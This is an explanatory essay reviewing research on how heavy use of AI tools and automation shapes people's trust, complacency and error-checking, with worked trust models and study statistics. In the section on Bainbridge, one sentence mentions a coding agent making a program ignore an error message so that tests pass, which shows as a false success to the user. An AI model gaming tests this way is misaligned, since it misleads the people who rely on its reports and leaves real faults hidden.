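Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who flew four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones also tried to detect the threats and were 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The weights that best fitted their ratings were generally larger for failures than for successes, and most people started out with a favourable view. The model's predictions typically missed the actual ratings by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models.

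The model did not fit everyone. Four participants reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did, and some others' trust kept rising and falling without settling. Averaging all 39 participants would hide both groups.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants learned at once whether each detection was right. A developer may not learn for months, if ever, that an agent's code has a security hole. The model also assumes that the machine's ability stays the same, which describes AI tools poorly because their makers keep replacing the underlying AI model.

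It is also unclear whether people's trust ends up below the tool's reliability. A trust rating of 0.82 is too low for a 90 percent reliable machine only if the person means that she expects it to succeed 82 percent of the time. The participants rated the drones' reliability on a separate scale, which suggests that the researchers considered trust and perceived reliability to be different. The evidence that failures affect trust more than successes do is therefore stronger than the evidence that people undertrust the tool by any particular amount.

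The model also doesn't explain why people would trust a better tool less. If the agent's success rate on the same tasks in the example rose from 90 to 99 percent, the developer's trust would settle at 0.98. Her trust could fall only if something else also changed, such as the difficulty of the tasks she gave it.

People can also lose trust in a tool that has never failed them. *TIP* (2023) extends the same kind of model to teams, where a person adjusts her trust in a robot after comparing it with the trust a teammate reports. The model assumes that teammates report their trust honestly. A developer whose colleague has just lost a day's work to an agent might reasonably become more careful with her own agent, but if she hears mostly about other people's failures, she gets a distorted sample of how agents perform.

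### People who abandon an algorithm after seeing it err

In the five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people could lose money by reacting to an algorithm's errors. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used each student's application to predict how well the student had later done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

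The researchers varied what people saw beforehand. One group saw the model make 15 predictions, along with the true results. Another group made 15 predictions themselves and then saw the true results. A third did both, and a fourth did neither. Before making ten more predictions, everyone chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for all ten. Each counted prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned them a dollar.

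The model was more accurate than the people who saw both sets of practice predictions, with an average error of 23 percentiles compared with their 27. Yet people who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Their confidence in it was also lower, at about 2.6 on a five-point scale compared with 3.1. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

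The effect recurred among 1,036 people who ranked states by number of airline passengers, although their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also recurred when people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so pride in their own predictions can't fully explain it. Across the five experiments, 83 percent of those who saw both the model and a human make predictions saw the model do better. Even they were usually less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one experiment.

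In the large airline experiment, most participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction bet on it, even after seeing its errors. Seeing the errors did put some of them off: 55 percent of those who had seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 63 percent of those who had not.

People's beliefs about the model make the result harder to interpret. In the first experiment, those who had seen no predictions thought the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47 percent of the time. Judging by the bonuses, it did so about 18 percent of the time. People who had watched only the model estimated 28 percent, so seeing its errors had made their estimates more accurate. But they also thought their own predictions would come that close about a third of the time, when participants managed about 14 percent. They made a worse choice despite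 judging the model more accurately, because they still overestimated themselves. A developer who has learned how often her agent writes bugs can make the same mistake if she has never counted her own.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, dispute other researchers' use of these experiments as proof that people generally dislike algorithms. They point out that participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human.

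Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, were told that either an algorithm or other people had estimated 163 pounds, and guessed again. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. Someone who went from 150 pounds to 156 would have moved 6 of the 13 pounds, or 0.46. The average was 0.45 for people who thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. People also gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm when predicting how popular songs would be and whom a stranger would find attractive.

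The two sets of results are consistent, because participants in these experiments did not see the algorithm fail and so were in much the same position as Dietvorst's participants who had not seen it perform. People may well favour an algorithm until they see it make mistakes. Professionals who made forecasts regularly were an exception. They gave algorithmic advice less weight than other people did, which made them less accurate. They were experienced at forecasting but not necessarily at using algorithms, so their resistance is better evidence about senior professionals than about heavy users.

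A preference for algorithms is not universal either. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people divided about equally when given a simple choice between a human decision-maker and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many came to favour the algorithm more after learning something about it, but many others did not change their preference.

The experiments on algorithm aversion also forced people to accept all of the model's predictions or none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) relaxed that rule in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a mathematics test and told them that the available model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of the people who could not change the model's predictions, 32 percent chose to use it, compared with 76 percent of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

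People were more willing to use a model when they could adjust its predictions even slightly. In a second experiment, 47 percent of people used a model they couldn't adjust, compared with 71 percent when they could change each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 68 percent when they could change it by up to 2. Those limited to 2 percentiles changed the predictions by 1.3 on average. People who could make adjustments also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model.

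These participants had read about the model's errors but had not yet seen them. In a third experiment, people therefore worked with the model first and learned how they had done. Those who could modify its predictions were more satisfied, more likely to believe the model was better than they were, and more likely to use an algorithm again. Most AI tools already give users this kind of control, since they can rewrite a chatbot's paragraph or correct a line of generated code. Users who have lost some trust in a tool can keep using it and fix what they dislike, which may be one reason doubt and heavy use so often go together.

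### Tests with language models

Unlike a formula for predicting exam results, a language model argues for its answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people still learn from its errors. In the first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and found out the correct answer.

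The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer when it had disagreed with theirs.

| Assistant's answers | First conversation | Fourth conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 80% | 95% |
| Right half of the time | 77% | 54% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% |

Students relied heavily on the assistant at first, then relied on it more or less depending on how accurate it had been. They adjusted only when they learned the correct answers. In later experiments without that feedback, an assistant's earlier accuracy did not affect reliance in this way.

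The falls in the table are larger than the rise. This is consistent with failures weighing more than successes, but reliance that starts at 80 percent can rise by only 20 points. Students also did not end up trusting the assistants too little. By the fourth conversation, they followed the assistant that was right half the time in 54 percent of cases, which roughly matched its accuracy. They followed the always-wrong assistant far more often than its accuracy justified. In a fifth conversation, about a question they had been unsure of, 61 percent of them still adopted the always-wrong assistant's answer.

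A handful of conversations is far less than heavy use, and each percentage in the table is based on only about 20 people. The instructions also called the assistant "an advisor" and did not tell the students that it was an AI. In a later experiment that compared AI advisors with human ones, participants followed the AI 83 percent of the time and the humans 65 percent. A record of good advice also helped the AI more than it helped the humans. People were more forgiving of human forecasters in 2015, but human advisors do not seem to have benefited from this in the later experiment.

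Outside the laboratory, people report very different reactions to language models' errors. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how their trust had changed after hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Forty-nine percent reported no change, 20 percent a small decrease and 31 percent a significant loss. Some of those with the largest losses had not known about hallucinations before the survey and probably lost trust when it showed them an example.

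This is roughly what Guo and Yang's model predicts. An error changes a user's opinion much more if she expected none than if she already allowed for some. One participant recalled believing "almost naively" that the chatbot would probably answer every question correctly. But the answers rely on people's memories of how much they used to trust AI, and someone who has become used to its errors may not remember being surprised by them.

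Only 3 percent of the participants expressed unrestricted trust. More often, participants adjusted their trust to how much a mistake would matter. One said they trusted the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70 to 80 percent if it had to be correct.

### How people regain trust

Repeated successes can restore trust, but the process can be slow. The developer needed 38 in a row. An explanation may work faster. When Dzindolet and colleagues told students why the automated aid might make errors, the students trusted and relied on it more.

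The San Diego lecture on how Copilot works and what it gets wrong had a similar effect. Students' average agreement that they could predict what Copilot would do rose from 2.59 to 3.58 out of 5 after the lecture. Shah and colleagues found that a quarter of the students whose trust had risen mentioned incorrect code when they explained why. An error need not lower trust if it helps a person understand where the tool goes wrong. After the project, 29 percent of the students whose trust had not changed said Copilot had performed as they expected.

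Chatbots often give no explanation when they make an error. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), which proposes a way to design their responses to errors, cites research indicating that unexplained errors can damage trust and that users may interpret a chatbot's silence after an error as abandonment. It also suggests that a good recovery could leave trust stronger than before. That idea comes from psychological theory about human relationships, where an apology can signal that someone will behave differently. A chatbot's apology is weaker evidence of change, since the same model may make the same mistake in the next conversation.

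Users also have little basis for judging whether an explanation is true. The students who talked to the consistently wrong assistant noticed that it was often wrong but could not tell why. When Jones and colleagues asked them how likely two causes were, they rated honest errors 5.7 out of 7 on average and deliberate instructions to mislead 5.9. A believable account of an innocent mistake could have regained some students' trust, even though the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for wrong answers. In the soldier experiments, explaining why the aid might err also raised students' trust in it, even when its performance did not warrant the increase.

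## When use leads people to stop checking and when it makes them doubt

Whether heavy users become doubtful or complacent depends largely on how many errors they notice and how much weight they give each one. An error can lower a user's trust only if the user notices it. A developer who reads her agent's changes closely sees most of its failures and gives each one a lot of weight, so after a year she may trust the agent too little. A colleague who approves the same agent's changes without reading them sees few failures and assumes the rest of its work succeeded, so over the same year he may come to trust it too much.

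### Operators who overlooked failures

The classic evidence of complacency comes from a flight simulation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people track a target and manage fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people noticed far fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it changed every ten minutes.

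*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure in more detail, for 24 participants. In each ten-minute block, 16 faults appeared on four gauges, and the automation corrected most of them. The researchers told all participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed by pressing a key. For each person in one group, the automation caught either 14 of the 16 faults (87.5 percent) in every block or 9 (56 percent) in every block. For the other group, it alternated between these two levels.

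In the first ten minutes the groups did about equally well. In all eleven later blocks, the group with varying automation caught significantly more of the faults that the automation missed. Their detection rate exceeded 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the varying group.

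When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the level of reliability made no significant difference to how well people monitored it. People whose automation missed seven faults in every block monitored it about as poorly as people whose automation missed two. The subgroups were small, so the researchers could have failed to detect a real difference, but the result suggests that a tool doesn't have to be very good for its users to stop watching it.

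The 1992 report explains complacency with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and strengthen that view each time it behaves the same way. The simulation's design may also have contributed, because a fault that nobody caught disappeared after ten seconds, and a participant busy with the fuel tanks might never learn that she had missed it.

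When monitoring was their only task, participants in the 1993 paper detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. Those who missed failures while also doing other tasks were able to spot them but had stopped looking. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* later found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not overcome it. It also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

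Experiencing a failure may affect people more than a warning does. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a system with the help of an aid that diagnosed faults, and varied how long people used the aid before it failed. Failures changed people's trust, complacency and automation bias more than correct recommendations did.

### Bainbridge on monitoring what one no longer practises

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described a deeper problem with asking people to supervise machines. She observed that companies automate industrial processes because machines control them better than operators do, then ask the operators to make sure the machines are working properly.

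The operator is poorly prepared to do this. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. An operator who has only watched the process for years may therefore have become inexperienced again, yet he has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Someone controlling a plant by hand also keeps track of its current state and what will probably happen next, but a passive supervisor needs time to work these out.

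Bainbridge also cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She did not recommend adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because operators would then stop trusting the system.

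Some of these problems apply to coding agents more than others. A developer reviewing a finished change doesn't have to monitor a display that rarely moves, and she can take as long as she likes. But to review it well, she needs to know what good code for that system looks like, and she learned that partly by writing it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Similarly, a developer who trained before agents existed may review code well for years, but a graduate who has always used them may never learn to.

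Bainbridge's advice most relevant to trust is that "automatic systems should fail obviously." She noted that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. A coding agent can do something similar by making a program ignore an error message so that the tests pass. The user sees a success and trusts the agent more.

A follow-up article, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, concluded from case studies that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Operators do not always trust automation, though. Bainbridge knew of one plant where they took over from the automatic controls at night when no managers were there.

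### Errors on tasks that people find easy

Errors on easy tasks can damage trust more than errors on difficult ones. In two experiments, people searched for targets with an automated aid that made mistakes only on difficult searches, only on easy ones, or on both. People who saw the aid get easy searches wrong trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult ones, and they performed worse overall. Missed targets and false alarms had similar effects.

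These people may have reasoned that an aid that fails at something easy will surely fail at something hard. It is usually reasonable to assume this about a person, but AI tools do not always fail at the same tasks as people. An agent might track down an obscure memory fault and then miscount the items in a short list. A developer who catches the miscount may also reject the correct diagnosis of the memory fault.

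In a related experiment, reported in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants tried to recognise an image they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and then gave a final answer. They did this 40 times and rated their trust in the aid after each attempt. When the aid was wrong, their trust fell slightly more if their own first answer had been right, although this difference was only marginal. When the aid was right, their trust rose more if their first answer had been wrong.

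If this pattern holds for AI tools, people who are good at a task gain less trust from a tool's successes and lose more from its failures. A novice may be impressed when an agent produces a working program he could not have written. An expert who could have written it in ten minutes has less reason to be impressed, and she is more likely to notice when the agent makes a mistake.

### When users notice only some of the errors

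In the trust model described earlier, a person notices every result. Suppose instead that she notices only a share *d* of the tool's errors (her error detection rate) and counts the others as successes. This addition to Guo and Yang's model is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for real users.

Take the agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks, used by someone for whom a failure weighs twice as much as a success. Out of 100 tasks, 10 fail and she notices 10*d* of them. She therefore counts 100 − 10*d* successes. After many tasks, her trust settles at

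trust = (1 − 0.1d) / ((1 − 0.1d) + 2 × 0.1d) = (1 − 0.1d) / (1 + 0.1d)

| Error detection rate (d) | Failures noticed per 100 tasks | Trust settles at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.53 | 5.3 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.98 |

If a user notices every error the agent makes, she ends up trusting it too little. If she notices only one error in ten, she trusts it almost completely, although it still fails on 10 percent of tasks. Her trust matches the agent's true reliability only if she notices about 53 percent of its errors.

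That balance point hardly depends on how good the agent is. If *r* is its reliability and *w* is the number of successes that one failure outweighs, trust is accurate when

d = 1 / (1 − r + r·w)

With *w* = 2, this gives 0.53 for an agent that is 90 percent reliable and 0.50 for one that is 99 percent reliable. The weight on failures matters more than the agent's reliability. To avoid trusting the 90 percent reliable agent too much, someone who gives failures three times the weight of successes needs to notice only 36 percent of its errors, while someone who weighs both equally has to notice every one. Extra weight on failures can therefore make up for failures that a person never sees.

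In practice, the error detection rate also depends on trust, because people check less when they expect good work. Suppose the developer reads everything and notices every error while her trust is below 0.90, but only skims and notices one error in ten once it reaches 0.90. If she starts at 0.95, she skims from the beginning and her trust will probably rise towards 0.98. A sceptical colleague with the same habits who starts at 0.30 reads everything, and he keeps doing so because his trust rises only towards 0.82. If both always noticed every error, both would end up at 0.82.

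Luck can decide whether the same user with the same agent ends up doubtful or complacent. If the agent fails on the developer's first task and she notices, her trust drops from 0.95 to 0.86 and she begins reading everything. She will go back to skimming after eight successes in a row, which the agent has a 43 percent chance of producing. If it fails again before then, she will need a longer run of successes, and she may settle into the same doubts as her colleague.

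### Confidence in AI and critical thinking

The vicious circle in this example requires people to check less as they become more confident in a tool. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that they do. The researchers surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 occasions when they had used it, and reported thinking critically, for example by checking facts or testing code, on 59 percent of them.

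Participants also rated their confidence, from 1 to 5, that the AI could do each task. Each additional point was associated with half the odds of thinking critically (the coefficient was −0.69 in a logistic regression). Halving the odds would lower a 60 percent chance of thinking critically to 43 percent. Each additional point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30 percent higher odds, and each point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output with about 36 percent higher odds.

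General trust in generative AI did not predict critical thinking once the researchers accounted for confidence in the particular task. A developer who says in a survey that she distrusts AI may therefore still accept its summary of a meeting without checking it. The same person can fail to check AI's output on one kind of work and doubt it on another.

Some participants said the task was too trivial to need critical thinking, and for a social media post they may well have been right, so not all of the unchecked work reflects complacency. People may also feel most confident in AI on easy tasks, where there is less to check. The survey relied on people's accounts of their own thinking at one point in time, so it can't show that growing confidence caused anyone to check less. Ye, Liu and Butz found a comparable association, also only a correlation, in people working with an automated vehicle,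 who trusted it more when they were less aware of the situation.

### Errors that look like correct answers

People can overlook an AI's error even while examining its answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone. They then showed each physician an AI system's answer and its cited sources, asked whether the sources supported the answer, and let the physician revise their original response.

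Overall, the AI raised the share of correct answers from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in 48 cases, a physician had been right and the AI was wrong. When the physicians thought that none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92 percent). When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23 (34.8 percent).

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. A wrong answer that seemed to have support may have been an answer to a harder question. The physicians also had good reason to take citations seriously, because when most of those who rated a question saw support for the AI's answer, it was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent otherwise. Looking for a supporting source was a useful check, but it failed on a minority of answers, and people who use such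 a check every day may see few signs that it fails.

Complex code may hide errors in a similar way. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes. The developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. An explanation from the AI may not help. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and that adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

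Other trials have found very little harm from wrong AI advice, but a low overall rate of harm may mean either that people catch the AI's errors or only that it makes few of them. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists' diagnoses became less accurate with AI in 0.6 percent of observations, and only 0.2 percent met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's mistake. Those percentages include all the observations in which the AI was right. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong, or 35 percent, but those 17 cases were just 2 percent of all 736 decisions.

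### How soon people learn the result

Many errors that a careful reader misses show up as soon as someone runs the code. This quick feedback can raise trust as well as lower it. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students came to rely more on an accurate assistant and less on an inaccurate one, but only when they found out the correct answers.

Software gives its users fast feedback about some faults and almost none about others. One participant in the survey by Lee and colleagues had an AI model write code for a web application, ran it to check for errors, and watched how it behaved. This would reveal a broken button within seconds, but probably not a flaw that let a stranger read customers' data.

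Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people worked on programming tasks that involved security. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Even if someone finds a security flaw in such code a year later, the developer may have forgotten that an agent wrote that part of the program, so her opinion of the agent may not change.

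Quick feedback can therefore show a heavy user exactly how often her agent's code crashes while leaving her with almost no idea how often it is unsafe. If she judges the agent by the faults she sees, she could distrust it on ordinary features, where its mistakes do little harm, and overtrust it on security.

### Changing reliability and divided attention

AI tools vary in reliability much more than a cockpit display, but this may not protect their users from complacency. People in the flight simulation could not tell when the automation was in a good or a bad period, whereas users of AI tools often believe they can tell when the AI will be reliable. One of Lee and colleagues' participants said that ChatGPT "usually gives good answers" to straightforward factual questions. Another never thought about checking its work when asking it to make a passage sound professional. Someone who sorts tasks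 like this may assume the AI is equally reliable on every task within a category, and stop checking the categories it usually gets right.

People may stop checking without deciding to. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of an operator, based on the principles of artificial neural networks. The simulation reproduces complacency, the effect of varying reliability, and the benefit of periodically handing control back to the operator. This suggests that ordinary learning could be enough to produce complacency, though it does not prove that human attention works this way.

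Some people fail to check because they are busy with other tasks, as in the flight simulation, and others because they are in a hurry. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 44 participants gave lack of time as a reason for not thinking critically. One was a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing their job, and used AI to save time.

Time pressure by itself has had mixed effects in experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated tumour cell percentages in tissue samples with AI support. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent), they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice. This happened about equally often with and without time pressure, although the resulting errors appeared larger under pressure. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), the urgency of a software patch changed how 37 participants reviewed it and what they thought of its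 quality, but not whether they decided to reuse it. Looking at the AI's answer may matter more than having plenty of time.

### Who answers for the mistakes

People have more reason to look for errors when they will have to answer for them. A pharmacist in Lee and colleagues' survey double-checked documents she had written with ChatGPT because a mistake could lead to her suspension. A marketer who wrote campaigns with ChatGPT left the checking to another part of the team. Both may have trusted the AI equally, but the pharmacist was more likely to find errors that would make her trust it less.

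Software teams divide this responsibility through code review, in which a developer submits a change, called a pull request, and a colleague decides whether it is good enough to include. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking the same questions about pull requests written mainly by people and those written mainly by AI.

| What reviewers reported | Human-written | AI-written |
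| --- | --- | --- |
| Would block approval if still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Pause the review because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

About 65 percent said they initially trusted AI-written changes less, and 61 percent said they required more evidence. They also relied less on what they knew about the author, such as a colleague's track record, and cared more about the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI. Some of their caution may therefore come from doubt that anyone understands the code, rather than from expecting it to be wrong.

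Reviewers may be less strict about AI-written code than they say. Asking people to compare human and AI authorship encourages them to describe a difference, and in Singh and colleagues' experiment, labelling code as human or AI-written had no clear effect on whether developers accepted it. But the experiment involved small individual changes, and reviewers may care more about who wrote a large change that they will have to maintain.

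Some teams try to keep responsibility with the person who submits the code. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), an analysis of developers' discussions about poor AI-generated work, found wide support for the principle "It's not AI's code, it's my code". It also describes developers who require people to review their own code before passing it on, or who refuse to review pull requests of more than 500 lines. Developers who join discussions about "AI slop" are probably more annoyed by it than most. Still, their rules make people who use AI more likely to see its errors themselves, instead of leaving them for a reviewer to find.

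### Skill in the task

Knowing a task well only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

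The two groups did almost equally well when the advice was right, so their difference in skill showed only when it was wrong. An employer who compared their work on an accurate system would have little reason to think one group would supervise it more safely. Even the very experienced radiologists, who rated most mammograms correctly when the advice was right, rated more than half incorrectly when it was wrong.

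Less skilled users may also not know what to look for. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 58 participants described difficulty inspecting AI answers, for example because they knew too little about the subject. Such a person can grow more trusting with every answer without learning whether the answers are any good. If Bainbridge was right that unused skills deteriorate, heavy users who stop doing a task themselves could gradually lose the ability to check it.

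Several conditions can affect the same user at once, sometimes in opposite directions. A developer's experience and her responsibility for the code both make her more likely to notice an agent's errors, but she has fewer chances to notice them when the agent works while she is in a meeting.

| Condition | Tends to lower trust or increase checking | Tends to raise trust or reduce checking | Main weakness of the evidence |
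| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible errors | Obvious mistakes, especially on easy tasks | Mistakes in complex code or with convincing citations | Few cases of wrong advice in the physicians' study |
| Quick feedback | Prompt results from an unreliable tool | Prompt results from a reliable tool, or faults that stay hidden | Experiments lasted a few conversations |
| Varying reliability | Unpredictable changes in performance | Steady performance, even at a mediocre level | Mostly from simple automation |
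| Spare attention | Checking is the only task | Other work competes for attention | Mixed results for time pressure |
| Personal accountability | The user answers for mistakes | Someone else is expected to check | Mostly people's accounts of what they do |
| Skill in the task | The user could do the work herself | The user cannot judge the output | Experts also follow wrong advice |

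## Why a more capable tool can show its users more failures

AI tools improved between 2024 and 2025, but developers in Stack Overflow's survey reported less trust in them. In VentureBeat's *Stack Overflow data reveals the hidden productivity tax*, Stack Overflow analyst Erin Yepis said the result was surprising because she had expected trust to grow as the technology improved. Changes in who answered the survey probably explain part of the fall. But how many failures users see depends on the tool's accuracy, what they ask it to do, and how easily they can spot its mistakes. The last two also tend to change as the tool improves.

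### People give better tools harder work

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent 100 tasks a month. Ninety are short, such as renaming a function, and ten are long, such as adding a feature that affects twenty files. The agent succeeds on 95 percent of the short tasks and 50 percent of the long ones. A new version raises those rates to 98 percent and 70 percent. Because the agent now completes most long tasks, she gives it 60 of them a month instead of 10.

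| Per 100 tasks | Old agent | New agent, same work | New agent, harder work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long tasks | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Short tasks that fail | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Long tasks that fail | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| All failures | 9.5 | 4.8 | 18.8 |
| Long tasks that succeed | 5 | 7 | 42 |

The new agent is better at both kinds of task, yet she sees almost twice as many failures. If she had kept doing the same work, failures would have halved. If a share *x* of her tasks is long, the new agent fails on 2 + 28*x* percent of all her tasks, so she sees more failures than before once long tasks make up more than about 27 percent of the total. This is Simpson's paradox, as in the survey averages, but here the mix of tasks changed, not the mix of people.

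Whether her trust falls depends on whether she judges short and long tasks separately. If she judges all the agent's work together and weighs failures twice as heavily as successes, her trust under the earlier model settles at 0.83 for the old agent and 0.68 for the new one. If she judges them separately, her trust rises from 0.90 to 0.96 on short tasks and from 0.33 to 0.54 on long ones. Harder work therefore lowers trust in all of a tool's output only among people who don't distinguish between tasks.

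Failures on long tasks also waste more time. If she loses five minutes to a failed short task and an hour to a failed long one, that adds up to about 5 hours a month with the old agent and 18 with the new one. But she also gets 42 long tasks done instead of 5, so she could reasonably consider the new agent far more useful and also far more trouble.

Some users may keep delegating harder tasks until they reach the failure rate they are willing to accept. For example, a user might delegate any task that the agent has at least a 70 percent chance of completing. Each time the agent improves, harder tasks meet that threshold, and the hardest ones she delegates still fail about 30 percent of the time. Those failures reflect her threshold more than the agent's ability.

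OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers gave coding agents increasingly long and higher-level tasks during the year, although agents still did very little high-level planning. The agents' success rates generally rose at each level of difficulty from January to July. But in the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake, since the researcher may have changed her mind. Still, someone who moves from ten-minute tasks to day-long ones will probably have to correct the agent more often, even on work that turns out well.

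The amount of work has grown too. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) describes a survey of 7,258 web developers in which the average share of code written by AI doubled in a year, from about 28 to 56 percent. If the developers produced the same amount of code in both years, AI would have had to make half as many mistakes per line to keep its total mistakes from rising. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, an elevenfold increase. If the number of tasks grew as fast as the running time and the failure rate halved, researchers would still see more than five times as many failures. Someone who remembers how many times the agents failed this week might then trust them less, although someone who looks at the failure rate would trust them more.

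### Ability is uneven

A tool that can do one difficult thing may fail at another that seems no harder. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates that OpenAI published in November. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human help on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. They succeeded on only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

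Because the success rates differ so much, a researcher's opinion of the agents could depend mostly on her job. If she gave them eight monitoring tasks for every two serving tasks, 68 percent would succeed. If her project changed and the proportions reversed, only 36 percent would succeed, even though the agents were the same. She would have good reason to trust them less with serving code, but not with monitoring.

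Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call AI models "jagged" because they perform like experts on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. They argue that developers should measure and describe this unevenness for each model, partly to make models easier to use. Without such a description, users have to discover the weak spots themselves.

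*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures failures on simple tasks with 544 questions that need no expertise. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. With several tries, the same five models got at least one correct answer in every family, so they were able to solve these problems but did not do so every time.

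The researchers chose starting questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong and that people would find absurd to get wrong, so models probably make fewer errors on ordinary easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, which matters less to a developer who works mainly with text. The test also covered single answers rather than the longer tasks that agents do.

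Even when a model's error rate is small, a heavy user will see mistakes often. Suppose a model gets 3 percent of easy questions wrong. Someone who asks one question a week will wait about 33 weeks, on average, for the first mistake, while someone who asks 50 a day will see an average of one or two a day. Both would measure the same error rate if they kept a long enough record, but the occasional user may believe for months that the model never fails at anything easy.

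The most reliable model in the test also had the smallest gap between its best and its consistent performance, 7.6 percentage points, compared with 80.1 points for the worst, so unevenness does not mean that better models fail more often. Still, an improvement can make the remaining failures more surprising. A user expects little from a model that is bad at everything, but after a model solves a problem that would have taken her a week, she may expect it to count mugs correctly.

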